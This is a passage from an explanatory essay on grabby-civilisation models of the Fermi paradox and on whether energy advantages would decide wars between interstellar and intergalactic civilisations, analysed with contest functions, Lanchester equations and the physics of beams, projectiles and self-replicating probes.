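where c is the speed of light. For one that starts a billion light-years away and spreads at half the speed of light, this lasts a billion years. At 90 per cent of light speed, it lasts only 111 million years. Most places from which anyone could see a fast expander are places it has already taken, where nobody like us could evolve. Slow expanders would leave many observers with a view of enormous changed regions, far larger in the sky than the full Moon. As nobody sees any, Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations, if they exist, spread at more than half the speed of light.

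With these numbers, grabby civilisations would control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe today. Each would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, so they would be roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light-years apart, based on the paper's count of galaxies. If our descendants also expanded, they would meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

If the model is right and the Milky Way has had other civilisations, then almost every civilisation levels off or dies. Suppose that most civilisations never become grabby and last about a million years. With six steps, more than 10,000 non-grabby civilisations would have to arise for every grabby one before we should expect even one to have existed in our galaxy's past. For us to expect one to be active in the galaxy now, there would have to be more than ten million for every grabby one.

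### What the grabby model assumes

Kipping notes that in 2025 Mills and colleagues forcefully challenged the claim that evolution had to pass through hard steps. If they are right, the power law loses its basis and most of the puzzle about why we appeared so early disappears. The puzzle also shrinks if planets around small, long-lived stars are rarely habitable, although Hanson and colleagues show that this would have to be true of nearly all of them.

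A more basic objection to the deadline argument is that it treats humanity as a random pick from all the civilisations that will ever exist, which makes our early date seem surprising. But any early civilisations will see what we see, however many come later. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* rejects the usual way of treating oneself as a random observer, and asks only how likely each theory makes it that someone with exactly our evidence exists. On that approach, whether expanders fill the universe later makes no difference to whether we exist now, so our early date would not be evidence for them.

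Anthropic reasoning also gives odd results when one counts the observers inside large civilisations. *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* argues that a straightforward version predicts that we belong to a civilisation spanning our galaxy, which we do not. Hanson and colleagues avoid this by counting only civilisations that arise outside grabby territory. This choice is reasonable for their purpose, but their result depends on it.

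Using our date as a typical birth date for grabby civilisations also seems strange, since humanity is not one. Proponents of the method compare it with estimating a planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump, without jumping. The method works if humanity has a real chance of becoming grabby and nothing about our time and place is unusual. If no civilisation ever becomes grabby, our date cannot be a typical birth date for one.

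The speed estimate assumes that settlement changes how a galaxy looks. Hanson and colleagues accept that the changes might be too subtle for astronomers to have noticed. In that case the estimate fails, expansion could be slower, and careful searches might find long circular borders in the sky between settled and unsettled regions. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) adds that a universe where most regions are full and ours is empty is hard to reconcile with the usual assumption that our region is typical. It also notes that astronomers could in principle test the idea by looking at very distant galaxies. The test would be poor at detecting the fastest expanders because their light would reach us only shortly before they did.

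Hanson and colleagues use the absence of visible civilisations as an input to their model. They choose an expansion speed at which we would expect to see none, so seeing none cannot also confirm the model.

### Other readings of the silence

Hanson and colleagues explain the silence by proposing that expanding civilisations exist but have not reached us yet. A simpler explanation is that there is nobody else. In a 2018 paper, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued that biologists know so little about the origin of life and intelligence that we could easily be alone, or nearly alone, in the observable universe. Suppose, for example, that someone thinks it equally likely that an average galaxy produces ten million civilisations or that only one galaxy in ten million produces any. On average they expect five million civilisations in each galaxy, yet they should also think there is a 50 per cent chance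 that ours has no others. Finding no others would not surprise them, and they could not infer from it whether civilisations expand.

Expansion might instead be hard to see. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that once AI systems can run and extend industry beyond a civilisation's home planet, sending probes becomes so easy and useful that at least some civilisations would do it. He imagines probes of about 10 kilograms travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light, which could cross the galaxy in some ten million years. Each needs 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about as much energy as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space at Earth's distance in nine hours. He expects the probes to preserve knowledge and living things, and to repair and copy themselves only under tight control. Searches for waste heat would not detect a galaxy settled this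 way.

Ivliev, however, thinks that even quiet expanders would have left traces in or near the Solar System, and he concludes from the lack of traces that no old civilisation within reach of us ever built such industry. The argument about cost is good, but that conclusion is weak, because a dormant 10-kilogram probe on a distant asteroid would be far too small for any telescope on Earth to detect. Civilisations that feared enemies would have another reason to hide their probes.

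Civilisations may also be short-lived. In a review of Hanson and colleagues for Centauri Dreams, Dave Moore describes his earlier calculation that spreading civilisations cannot be at all common if they last longer than about 20,000 years, because one would have reached Earth by now. If a new civilisation appeared in the Milky Way every 1,000 years and lasted for 10,000, ten million would have existed over ten billion years, but only about ten would be alive at any time, scattered among 100 billion stars. Such short lifetimes explain why we see no civilisations only if their colonies also die out before founding enough successors.

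We would expect to see an empty sky if civilisations level off, are very rare, arose only recently, or die out early. Suppose we give a 25 per cent chance to each of four possibilities: bright, expanding civilisations have long been common near us, civilisations usually level off, they are very rare, or expanding ones exist but are too recent or distant to have reached us. If the chance of seeing nothing is 1 per cent under the first possibility and close to 100 per cent under each of the others, then seeing nothing lowers the first to about 0.3 per cent and raises the others to about 33 per cent each.

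Other discoveries could distinguish between these explanations. Finding complex life on several nearby planets would make it less likely that civilisations are rare, although a later step, such as the rise of technology, could still be the rare one. Finding the ruins of a civilisation that had never left its own star would support the idea that civilisations level off or are short-lived. A group of distant galaxies all missing most of their starlight would be good evidence that expanding civilisations exist and have not yet reached us.

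## Whether the side with more energy would win a war

If expanding civilisations exist and last, some will eventually share a border. A common prediction is that the side with more energy would win a war between two such neighbours.

The argument that the side with more energy would win starts from the limits of technology. Physics limits how much push an engine can get from its fuel, how fast a craft can travel and how much computing a joule can power. A civilisation millions of years old has probably come close to these limits, and so has its neighbour. In its account of intergalactic war, 80,000 Hours imagines two civilisations that each use all the starlight of a galaxy and have nothing useful left to invent, so neither can surprise the other with a better weapon. Skill also stops being a separate advantage, because once both sides run the best possible minds, the side with more energy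 can run more of them. Each side can turn energy into weapons, shields, repairs or planning, so the main remaining difference between them is how much energy they have.

The assumption of equal technology is more plausible than it looks. Growing from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's whole output would take about 1,300 years at 2.4 per cent a year. If two civilisations start at random moments within a span of five billion years, the chance that they start within 1,300 years of each other is about one in two million. So when they meet, almost certainly either one is too far behind to compete or both have had enough time to reach the limits of technology.

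### What the journey costs

Michael Hart argued in 1986 that interstellar wars would be extremely rare, because they would take far more time and resources than wars on Earth. He thought a typical civilisation might fight a major war once in 50,000 years, or much less often. In *Xenology* (1979), Freitas had already rejected the idea that such wars would be too expensive.

Freitas's example is a warship of 190,000 tonnes that attacks a planet 100 light-years away. It speeds up for half the journey and slows down for the rest, at a rate that feels like Earth's gravity. The trip takes about 102 years at home but only nine on board. Freitas estimates that the journey needs 9 × 10²⁶ joules. The crew then melt the top ten metres of 0.1 per cent of the planet's surface, which destroys its main cities and takes another 10²² joules.

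| Who supplies the energy | Power in watts | Time needed for one ship |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity today | 2 × 10¹³ | 1.4 million years |
| A civilisation using the Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 seconds |
| A civilisation using the Milky Way's starlight | 10³⁷ | under a billionth of a second |

Freitas's figure is too low because it counts only the ship's kinetic energy at top speed and leaves out the fuel for stopping. To carry that fuel, a ship with a perfect rocket would have to weigh about 105 times as much at top speed. That raises the total to about 9 × 10²⁸ joules, or four minutes of the Sun's output, which is still trivial for a Type II civilisation.

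So Freitas is right that the energy for the journey would not deter such a civilisation. But his target is a single planet whose people do nothing to stop the ship, so we can learn little from it about how hard it would be to beat an equal. The example also doesn't answer Hart's point about time. The attackers' home world would not learn the result until about 200 years after launch, and a society of short-lived people might find that a good reason not to attack. Over very long periods, though, Hart's own estimate of one war every 50,000 years would allow 20 wars in a million years.

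### What a tenfold advantage is worth

If the journey is cheap, the cost of a war depends mainly on how much each side is willing to commit to it. A contest function, which economists use to model fights and rivalries, turns the two commitments into a chance of winning:

chance that the attack succeeds = A / (A + dD),

where A is the energy the attacker commits, D is the energy the defender commits and d is the defender's multiplier, meaning how many joules of attack one joule of defence can offset. The formula for two groups racing to claim a galaxy was the same with d equal to 1.

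If the attacker commits ten times as much energy as the defender, the attack succeeds 91 per cent of the time when d is 1, but only 9 per cent of the time when d is 100. With d at 100, the attacker would need 900 times the defender's energy for a 90 per cent chance of success. The value of d depends largely on how distance affects attack and defence.

The function has a more general form. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) describes it as the Tullock function, with a parameter γ that sets how strongly the ratio of resources affects the outcome. With the defender's multiplier included, it becomes

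A^γ / (A^γ + (dD)^γ).

The stronger side almost always wins when γ is large, but luck matters more when γ is small. The table gives the chance of success for an attacker with ten times the defender's energy.

| Defender's multiplier | γ = ½ | γ = 1 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 24% | 9% | 0.1% |

The claim that the side with more energy wins therefore holds only if d is small compared with the advantage in energy and γ isn't too small. If d is larger than the advantage, a high γ makes the attacker's position worse.

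Two civilisations that each filled one large galaxy would probably differ in power by a factor of ten or less, so a defensive advantage (d) of 100 would protect either from the other. A civilisation with 1,000 galaxies would still succeed in about 91 per cent of attacks on an isolated galaxy with that advantage, but only if it could use the energy of all 1,000 against it.

The outcome depends on the energy each side commits, which may be much less than it owns. A civilisation with ten times its neighbour's energy might commit 1 per cent of it to the war, while the neighbour, fighting for survival, commits 20 per cent. The neighbour would then commit twice as much energy, and the attack would succeed only a third of the time even with d at 1.

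The function also depends only on the ratio of the two sides' resources, so doubling both changes nothing. That may be wrong for wars in space, because a larger defender has more places to hide backups. An attacker with ten times the defender's energy might find it easy to destroy one settlement and nearly impossible to destroy a million scattered ones.

### When numbers beat quality

Lanchester's equations, named after the engineer Frederick Lanchester, describe how a fight might turn resources into victory. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, sets them out for two forces, red and green, whose units can all see and aim at each other:

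dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR,

where R and G are the numbers of units still fighting, and r and g are the numbers of enemy units that one red or one green unit destroys in a given time. The quantity

rR² − gG²

then stays the same throughout the battle, so red wins if it is positive at the start and green wins if it is negative. This is Lanchester's square law. A force's strength is the effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number.

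In MacKay's example, red has twice as many units, but each green unit is three times as effective. Red's strength is 4 (two squared) and green's is 3, so red wins. The square law is the most favourable case for the claim that the side with more energy would win. If both sides turn energy into identical units and one side has ten times as much energy, its strength is 100 times as great. It would destroy the enemy and lose about 0.5 per cent of its own units.

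The result changes when units fire into an area without seeing their targets, as artillery often does. Strength then rises only in proportion to numbers and falls as the enemy spreads out. Under this linear law, green beats red by 3 to 2 in MacKay's example. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) makes the same comparison. Under the square law an army can make up for poor fighters by adding a few more, but under the linear law it can't. A side with ten times as many identical units would still win, but would lose 10 per cent of its own. Fighting between stars may be closer to the linear law, because light lag makes each side fire at places where the enemy was years ago.

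Having more units also helps less if they arrive in separate groups. MacKay shows that a force's strength falls N-fold if the enemy can split it into N equal parts and fight them one after another. Suppose an attacker has ten times as many units as the defender, but each defending unit is 20 times as effective. If the attackers arrive together, their strength is 100 against 20 and they win. If they arrive in ten equal waves, their strength is 10 against 20, and the defender wins with 71 per cent of its units left. An attacker drawing on stars spread across a galaxy would have to launch some ships thousands of years before others for them all to arrive together.

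This is also a reason to doubt that skill would cancel out. Both sides have the same units in both versions of that example, and the result depends on how they fight.

Real battles fit these equations poorly. MacKay reports a study of many battles in which the best-fitting exponent for the effect of numbers was about 0.7, instead of the 2 of the square law. At that value, ten times as many units give only five times the strength. He expects a poor fit because the model describes constant slaughter, while good records tend to come from a series of small engagements. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that the basic equations also leave out reinforcements. A defender that could build replacements on the spot would do better than the equations predict.

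### A simulated galaxy

*Exploring Fermi's Paradox Using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer, 2024) uses the square-law equations to decide fights between colonists. The model galaxy is a flat disc with 200 habitable planets. Each inhabited planet has a population, an environment and a level of technology that affect one another, and all of a civilisation's planets share its technology. A planet with enough people and technology sends settlers to its nearest neighbour. If another civilisation already lives there, the settlers fight a share of that planet's population, and each side's technology sets how effective it is.

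In one worked example, 3,000 red fighters with an effectiveness of 0.1 meet 2,000 green fighters with an effectiveness of 0.3. Red's strength is 900,000 and green's is 1.2 million, so green wins with 1,000 fighters left. With equal technology, red would have won with about 2,200 left.

When two civilisations started at about the same time, each ended up with roughly half the galaxy. When one started slightly later, the older one either wiped it out or left it a few planets. Some younger civilisations survived because the older one had stopped expanding, after its planets had used up their colonisation attempts or run out of suitable neighbours.

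The simulation is evidence that an early start matters, but it doesn't test the energy claim, because energy isn't one of its variables. Nobody in it can attack from a distance, and a shipload of settlers has to fight the army of a whole planet. These rules favour defenders, which may partly explain why equal rivals ended up sharing the galaxy.

### Head starts

Energy would almost certainly decide a war between a society confined to one planet and a civilisation using the whole output of its star. The Sun gives off about 2 × 10¹³ times as much power as humanity uses. Even if d were a million, the contest function would give humanity about one chance in 19 million. How either side fought would matter little, because their earlier growth would already have settled the result.

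A head start matters less once both sides have spread widely. The volume that a steadily expanding civilisation holds grows with the cube of time, so one that starts 100 million years before an equally fast rival holds eight times as much space 200 million years after it starts, but only 1.4 times as much after a billion. A modest defence advantage would outweigh the smaller lead, so the latecomer would probably keep its territory.

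Inside one solar system, a head start might make war unnecessary. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate the others just by growing faster. If AI systems and robots could do all kinds of work, an economy could use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output. Its growth rate would then rise with its size:

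Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. If two separate economies begin with 60 and 40 per cent of world output, the larger has 86 per cent by the time it has grown tenfold, and 99 per cent by the time it has grown about 200-fold.

Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. It discusses several objections. The most convincing, in its view, is that followers can copy technology the leader had to invent. Another is that countries that trade grow together, so the leader would need to start with more than half of world output, alone or with its allies.

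A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, because nearly all of the Sun's light misses Earth. Suppose a country produces 90 per cent of world output because it has better technology. It would lose that position if others caught up, but if it had already claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, it would keep most of the energy. Forethought's 2025 essay *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that a company could do this too, without military action, but considers it unlikely. A company with a trillion dollars' worth of machines and a nine-month lead would have to double them every month to overtake the 400 trillion dollars' worth in the rest of the world before its lead ran out.

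It is less clear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of the solar system, and Forethought leaves the question open. Forethought also sets aside the possibility that rivals would use force to stop the leader while they still could, which seems the most serious gap in the argument.

One proposal divides the competition into a contest for Earth, then for the Sun's energy, then for the galaxy. It holds that the first two matter far more than the third, because whoever controlled the Sun's output could stop anyone else from leaving the solar system. Even a thousandth of a full Dyson swarm would collect about 19 billion times as much power as humanity uses now. The proposal estimates that a rival who began building a swarm four years late would have to invest about 80 times as much at the start to catch up. If the first builder's swarm grew steadily,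 though, a rival who noticed it after three months would need to invest only about 30 per cent more, and such a large project in space would be difficult to hide for long.

### Energy that has to reach its target

Having more energy helps an attacker only if it can deliver that energy to something it can find. If it could focus the Sun's whole output on Earth, the beam would supply enough energy to tear the planet apart in about a week. But if it knew only that its target was somewhere inside a disc as wide as Earth's orbit, and spread the beam over the whole disc, the beam would be about four times as intense as sunlight at Earth, which a habitat with good cooling could survive.

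Surprise can also reverse an advantage in energy. Suppose an attacker has a tenth of its neighbour's energy and d is 1. In an open war it would win about 9 per cent of the time. If its first strike destroyed 95 per cent of the neighbour's collectors, it would have twice as much energy as the neighbour and would win about 67 per cent of the time. The neighbour could guard against this by keeping stores of fuel and spare weapons far from its collectors.

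Such a strike would also have to be nearly complete. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a paper on deterrence between civilisations, argues that an attacker seeking total destruction could hardly ever be certain that it had succeeded. Self-copying machines make this even harder. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, survivors with one square kilometre of solar panels on a planet like Mercury could take it apart in 31 years and turn the last of the material into collectors about five years later. They would finish rebuilding before an attacker 100 light-years away could see the result of its strike.

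A war can be won by destroying the enemy or by taking what it owns, and destruction takes far less energy. An 86-tonne projectile at 90 per cent of light speed carries about 10²² joules, the energy Freitas thought enough to destroy a planet's main cities. Sending his warship to the same planet and stopping it there would take roughly nine million times as much, even with a perfect rocket. A ship that used Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion rocket to stop from 90 per cent of light speed would need to weigh about 40 million times as much at launch as on arrival. They mention ways of braking that need less fuel, such as a magnetic sail that pushes against the target galaxy's magnetic field, but leave them out of their plan to keep it conservative. An attacker with far more energy than its neighbour might therefore be able to ruin the neighbour's territory but not take it.

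## How distance changes the balance between attack and defence

How much an energy advantage helps in a war depends on how many joules of attack one joule of defence can offset, and that number probably grows with distance. The most detailed argument for this comes from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who published it in November 2025. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours set it out in a discussion recorded in March 2026. They imagine a war between two technologically mature civilisations, one using all the energy of the Milky Way and the other all that of Andromeda. Andromeda is so close that attack would be easier than between most galaxies. Assuming known physics and no travel faster than light, they still conclude that a prepared defender would have a strong advantage against beams, relativistic projectiles and invasion craft.

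### Beams

A beam of light loses little energy crossing the almost empty space between galaxies, and it gives no warning, because nothing travels faster than light. Wiblin supposes that an attacker could combine the lasers of many Dyson swarms to deliver 10³⁵ watts, about a hundredth of the Milky Way's starlight, to one planet-sized target. Tearing Earth apart takes about 2 × 10³² joules, so the beam would do it in about two milliseconds. Wiblin says a few microseconds, but either time is too short for anyone on the planet to notice.

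Focusing such a beam is harder than Millidge suggested. All laser light spreads, and at distance L it covers a spot with a radius of about

r = 1.22 λL/D,

where λ is the wavelength and D the width of the aperture, the opening or array that the light leaves from. According to *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous physics review of his essay, Millidge assumed that an aperture of about 1,000 kilometres could light up a spot a few hundred kilometres across in the neighbouring galaxy. At a wavelength of one micrometre, the spot would in fact have a radius of about 0.2 astronomical units (AU, the distance from Earth to the Sun), or 29 million kilometres. A spot with a radius of 300 kilometres needs an aperture of about 0.6 AU, nearly 100,000 times wider.

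The review then overcorrects by calling for an aperture of at least 10¹⁴ metres, or about 670 AU, which would produce a spot no more than 300 metres in radius. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) also overstates the difficulty of focusing a beam. It gives a one-kilometre laser a spot three light-years wide at Andromeda, 1,000 times too wide, and uses that figure to argue that beams don't work between galaxies.

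Even with these corrections, an attacker who knows a planet's position could still destroy it. An aperture of 0.6 AU would fit inside a Dyson swarm as wide as Earth's orbit, although the swarm's lasers would have to stay in step to within a fraction of a wavelength. Even with the smaller aperture, if the attackers could put 10³⁵ watts into the blurred spot, Earth would receive enough energy to tear it apart in about 13 hours.

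The physics review also objects that lasers spread across a galaxy could not act as one instrument, because signals between them would take thousands of years. This delay would stop the attackers from switching targets quickly, but they could still carry out a planned first strike, in which each swarm aimed its own beam and fired at a time agreed long before.

Moving protects a habitat better. When a beam from Andromeda arrived, the observations used to aim it would be five million years old. If the habitat had picked up an unpredictable speed of only one metre per second, it would be about 1,000 AU from where the attacker expected it. The beam's 0.2 AU spot would cover roughly one thirty-millionth of the area where the habitat could be.

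The attacker could widen the beam to cover that whole area, but this would weaken it. If the beam has power P and the target an unpredicted speed v, the intensity is

I = P / π(2Lv/c)².

With 10³⁵ watts and a speed of one metre per second, the intensity I is still about 900 times that of sunlight at Earth, enough to heat an ordinary habitat to about 1,500 kelvin. At 30 metres per second, or motorway speed, it is no higher than that of sunlight at Earth, even though the attacker would be using all that power on one habitat. Wiblin therefore advises a galactic civilisation to take hydrogen out of its stars and live in billions of habitats that change course at random.

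He treats stars and the swarms around them as easy targets because their motion is predictable, but that is probably too simple over five million years. To hit a swarm as wide as Earth's orbit, the attacker would have to know the star's average speed to within about a millimetre per second. A star passing a light-year away can change another star's speed by almost a metre per second, so the attacker would have to calculate the effect of each encounter to about one part in 1,000.

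The owner could also move the star. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* mentions Shkadov thrusters, huge mirrors that push a star along by reflecting part of its light. One could shift a star like the Sun by roughly half a light-year in five million years. The owner would have to vary the push, since the attacker could allow for a steady one.

Natural beams could not replace lasers as weapons. The black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87 drives a jet of matter about 5,000 light-years long, and a civilisation might try to aim a similar jet at a neighbour. If the jet spread by one degree, it would be 43,600 light-years wide by the time it reached the Milky Way from Andromeda, and its intensity would be about a twenty-millionth that of sunlight. Turning the black hole to aim the jet would take millions of years.

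### Relativistic projectiles

A projectile can carry sensors and thrusters to correct its aim in flight. If its sensors detect, with 10,000 years left to fly, that the target is 1,000 AU from the expected position, it needs a sideways speed of only about 500 metres per second to hit it. At 90 per cent of light speed, each kilogram of the projectile carries 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules, the energy of 28 million tonnes of TNT.

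Unguided projectiles would be nearly useless at this range. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* considers a trillion one-gram pellets spread across the face of a galaxy. They would arrive about 5,600 AU apart, much closer than the three light-years the paper calculates, but the chance that any would hit a given Earth-sized planet would still be about one in five quadrillion.

Unlike a beam, a projectile gives the defender warning, because the light from its launch arrives first. The longest possible warning is

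t = L/v − L/c.

A projectile launched from Andromeda at 90 per cent of light speed would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch, slightly more than the 250,000 years that Wiblin gives. At 99 per cent, the gap would be about 25,000 years.

A defender that missed the launch would have less time, because it might not see the projectile until it reached the galaxy. Gas between galaxies is so thin that the front of a projectile travelling at 90 per cent of light speed could stay within 25 degrees of absolute zero. The gas in the Milky Way's disc is about ten million times denser, at about one atom per cubic centimetre. It would deliver about 120 kilowatts to each square metre of the front, enough to make it glow at over 900 degrees Celsius. If the first light the defender detected had left the projectile 1,000 light-years away, the defender would have about 110 years to respond.

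Instead of destroying the projectile, the defender could use a laser to burn material off one side and push it off course. Space is so empty that the projectile would then probably hit nothing. The physics review objects that this would take a lot of energy, about 10²⁰ joules to give a million-tonne projectile a sideways speed of 25 metres per second, enough to make it miss by 100 kilometres after 4,000 seconds. But launching the same projectile would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ joules, about a million times as much, so the review's own figure favours the defender.

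The review overestimates how much time the defender has, though. A projectile seen one light-hour away at 90 per cent of light speed arrives only 400 seconds after the light that reveals it. A laser fired back at once would take about 190 seconds to reach it, leaving about 210 seconds before impact, so the push would have to be about 20 times as strong. The launch would still have taken about 60,000 times as much energy as the deflection. That ratio overstates the defender's advantage, because the projectile can correct its course and the defender has to find it first.

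Wiblin also suggests spreading dust along the likely approaches. A screen as wide as the Milky Way's disc could put an average of ten grains in the path of every square centimetre, each large enough to endanger Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes. It would have about 50,000 times the mass of the Sun, a tiny fraction of the mass of a galaxy with 10¹¹ stars. Only about one in 20,000 probes with a front of one square centimetre would get through undamaged.

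Attackers could respond with heavier projectiles or by clearing a path. Centauri Dreams' *Lasers* (2012) describes a ship with a screen flying more than 100 kilometres ahead, which signals when a grain has passed through it so that the ship's lasers can vaporise the grain or knock it aside. The design suits ships travelling at around a fifth of light speed. At 90 per cent, the signal from a screen 100 kilometres ahead would reach the ship only about 40 millionths of a second before the grain, so the screen would have to be much further ahead.

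The number of projectiles is a more serious threat than their mass. One day of a galaxy's starlight, converted perfectly, could launch about 7 × 10²¹ one-tonne projectiles at 90 per cent of light speed, or roughly 70 billion for every star in the target galaxy. All of them together would weigh only about a quarter more than Earth. At the ratio above, deflecting 70 billion of them would take less than a second of one star's light. The defender would therefore have enough energy, but it might not have enough lasers or see the projectiles early enough to push each one aside, so its advantage depends much more on early detection than on energy.

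### Invasion craft and what they carry

To take territory, an attacker needs craft that can stop when they arrive. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's objections that invasion ships have to carry their own braking fuel and that braking makes them conspicuous.

A fusion rocket's braking fuel can weigh millions of times as much as its cargo, so Wiblin understates the fuel problem when he says that slowing down takes basically the same amount of equipment again as speeding up.

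Larger invaders would be easier to see coming, so the risk of detection is a strong objection to sending a large fleet but a weak one to sending a small probe. A braking ship points its exhaust at its destination, and Millidge expects a large fleet to do so for thousands of years. A ship that slowed down by dragging a magnetic sail through thin gas would also be visible, because the drag would make it radiate. A small probe would be much fainter. If Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne fusion probe braked over 1,000 years to deliver its 30-gram replicator, its exhaust would carry an average of about 150 megawatts, the output of a small power station. A fleet that delivered a million tonnes with the same engines would give off about 5 × 10¹⁸ watts, some 250,000 times humanity's power use.

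*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* describes swarms of self-replicating probes as the most capable weapon between galaxies, because an attacker has to deliver only the first probes, which build the rest from the target galaxy's matter and energy. In its example, a million probes travel to Andromeda at a tenth of light speed, taking 25 million years, and then multiply tenfold every 5,000 years. By the paper's calculation, they would outnumber the galaxy's stars by hundreds of thousands to one within 55,000 years of arriving. No probe could cross a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide in that time, but the paper's later estimate of 2 to 10 million years for the whole conquest allows for travel.

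That estimate assumes that nobody fights back. In a settled galaxy, a seed would have to find unwatched material. Armstrong and Sandberg's machines would need 31 years to dismantle Mercury, and their industry would be small for most of that time. If the nearest defenders were five light-years away and sent help at 90 per cent of light speed as soon as they saw the work begin, it could arrive about 11 years after the work started.

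The defence would have to work nearly every time, however. If an attacker sent a billion seeds and the defenders stopped all but one in a million, 1,000 would land. Intercepting seeds at the edge of the galaxy would therefore not be enough. The defenders would also need watchers around every star to find and destroy any seeds that got through. Wiblin thinks this is feasible if there are enough spare watchers to cover losses from beams and projectiles.

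The probes might also fail without any enemy action. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* estimates that during a 25-million-year voyage, cosmic rays would flip each bit of an unprotected computer memory about eight times, so the probes would have to keep correcting errors throughout the flight. Copying would introduce more errors. If 999 copies in 1,000 were perfect, only about 37 per cent of probes would match the original after 1,000 generations. A probe that lost the instruction to attack but kept the instruction to multiply would spread faster than the others, because it would use no resources on fighting. These are good reasons to doubt that a swarm would stay under control, though better error correction could reduce both problems.

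### The same weapons at closer range

The table repeats the calculations for a target on Mars, at its average distance from Earth, and for one ten light-years away. The last column gives the unpredicted speed that would force an attacker using the Sun's whole output to spread the beam so widely that it was no stronger than sunlight.

| Target | Light lag, there and back | Drift at an unpredicted 1 m/s | Spot radius, 1,000 km aperture | Longest warning, projectile at 90% of light speed | Speed that weakens the beam to sunlight |
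|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 25 minutes | 1.5 km | 0.3 m | 83 seconds | 200,000 km/s |
| A star ten light-years away | 20 years | 630,000 km | 115 km | 13 months | 470 m/s |
| Andromeda | 5 million years | 1,000 AU | 0.2 AU | 280,000 years | 2 mm/s |

The target's drift and the beam's spot size both grow in proportion to distance, so a narrow beam covers the same small share of the target's possible positions at any range. Distance still helps the target, because a beam wide enough to cover all the positions weakens with the square of the distance, and the target has longer to move. A habitat ten light-years from a hostile swarm would have to change its speed by about 470 metres per second every 20 years, or 24 kilometres per second every 1,000 years, which is difficult for anything that carries its own fuel. In the war with Andromeda, a change of 30 metres per second every five million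 years is enough even against an attack of 10³⁵ watts.

This broadly fits Sandberg's view in *Anders Sandberg on war in space* that war looks unlikely at some scales but not at others. In Earth orbit, objects are close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous. Someone on Mars is much safer from Earth today, because a missile would take months to arrive and the target could move. Once civilisations could travel between stars, whole solar systems would be easy to reach, making war more likely again. At the scale of a galaxy, the time needed to set up a conflict might again discourage it. Sandberg says the pattern is very unclear and depends partly on physics.

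According to the table, the distance at which a target is safe depends on the attacker's power. Mars is far enough away to be safe from today's missiles, but a spacecraft at that distance could not dodge a Dyson swarm's beam. Ten light-years gives some protection against one swarm but hardly any against the combined output of a galaxy.

Spreading out can help defenders even over short distances. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of small satellites are already shifting the balance in Earth orbit towards defence.

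### The case for striking first

Gwern Branwen's *Colder Wars* (2009) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Wiblin's. Branwen compares space war to the early Cold War, when a first strike was tempting because attacks could come from everywhere at once, each was devastating, nothing could stop them, and the victim saw them too late. He thinks that all four conditions hold more strongly in space, and that a pre-emptive strike is therefore almost guaranteed.

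His preferred weapon is an asteroid. Attackers could slip into the Kuiper Belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, and push one towards the inner planets. The belt has some 70,000 bodies more than 100 kilometres wide and would be very difficult to patrol. The victim might not know whom to blame, because the weapon would have come from its own solar system.

Asteroids are slow, however. A body falling from 40 AU to Earth's orbit takes about 46 years, so people on Earth would have decades to notice it. Branwen's nightmare scenario is an attacker throwing a moon at nearly the speed of light, but this is far beyond most attackers. Accelerating Neptune's moon Triton to only half the speed of light would take the Sun's entire output for about 25,000 years. Accelerating Halley's Comet to the same speed would take two hours of that output, so a civilisation with a Dyson swarm could easily throw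 comets.

Blowing up such an object early would help, because most of the pieces would miss Earth. Branwen's argument that it would not help, because the same mass would still arrive at the same speed, holds only if the defenders act late. Suppose they broke up a billion-tonne block of ice, travelling at half the speed of light, a year before it reached Earth. If the pieces flew apart at 100 metres per second, they would spread over a disc some six million kilometres wide, and Earth would receive about one part in 250,000 of the mass. That would still carry about 6 × 10²² joules, more than half the energy of the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Breaking up the block five years before arrival would reduce the energy reaching Earth 25-fold.

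Branwen also gives the case for the defence, which is that a planet can have much bigger lasers than a spaceship, use its oceans to get rid of heat, and bury what it wants to protect. He finds it convincing that such a planet would beat any plausible fleet. But an asteroid could also carry buried lasers, which would only have to hold off the defenders until the asteroid hit, while the defenders would have to win outright. He says it is not clear which side this favours, but assumes it favours the attacker.

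*Colder Wars* assumes that the victims live on planets, and Wiblin agrees that planets are very vulnerable to attack. The two disagree mostly because Wiblin assumes that the defenders have already moved into habitats no attacker can find. *Colder Wars* is therefore a better guide to wars between neighbouring stars whose people still live on planets than to wars between galaxies.

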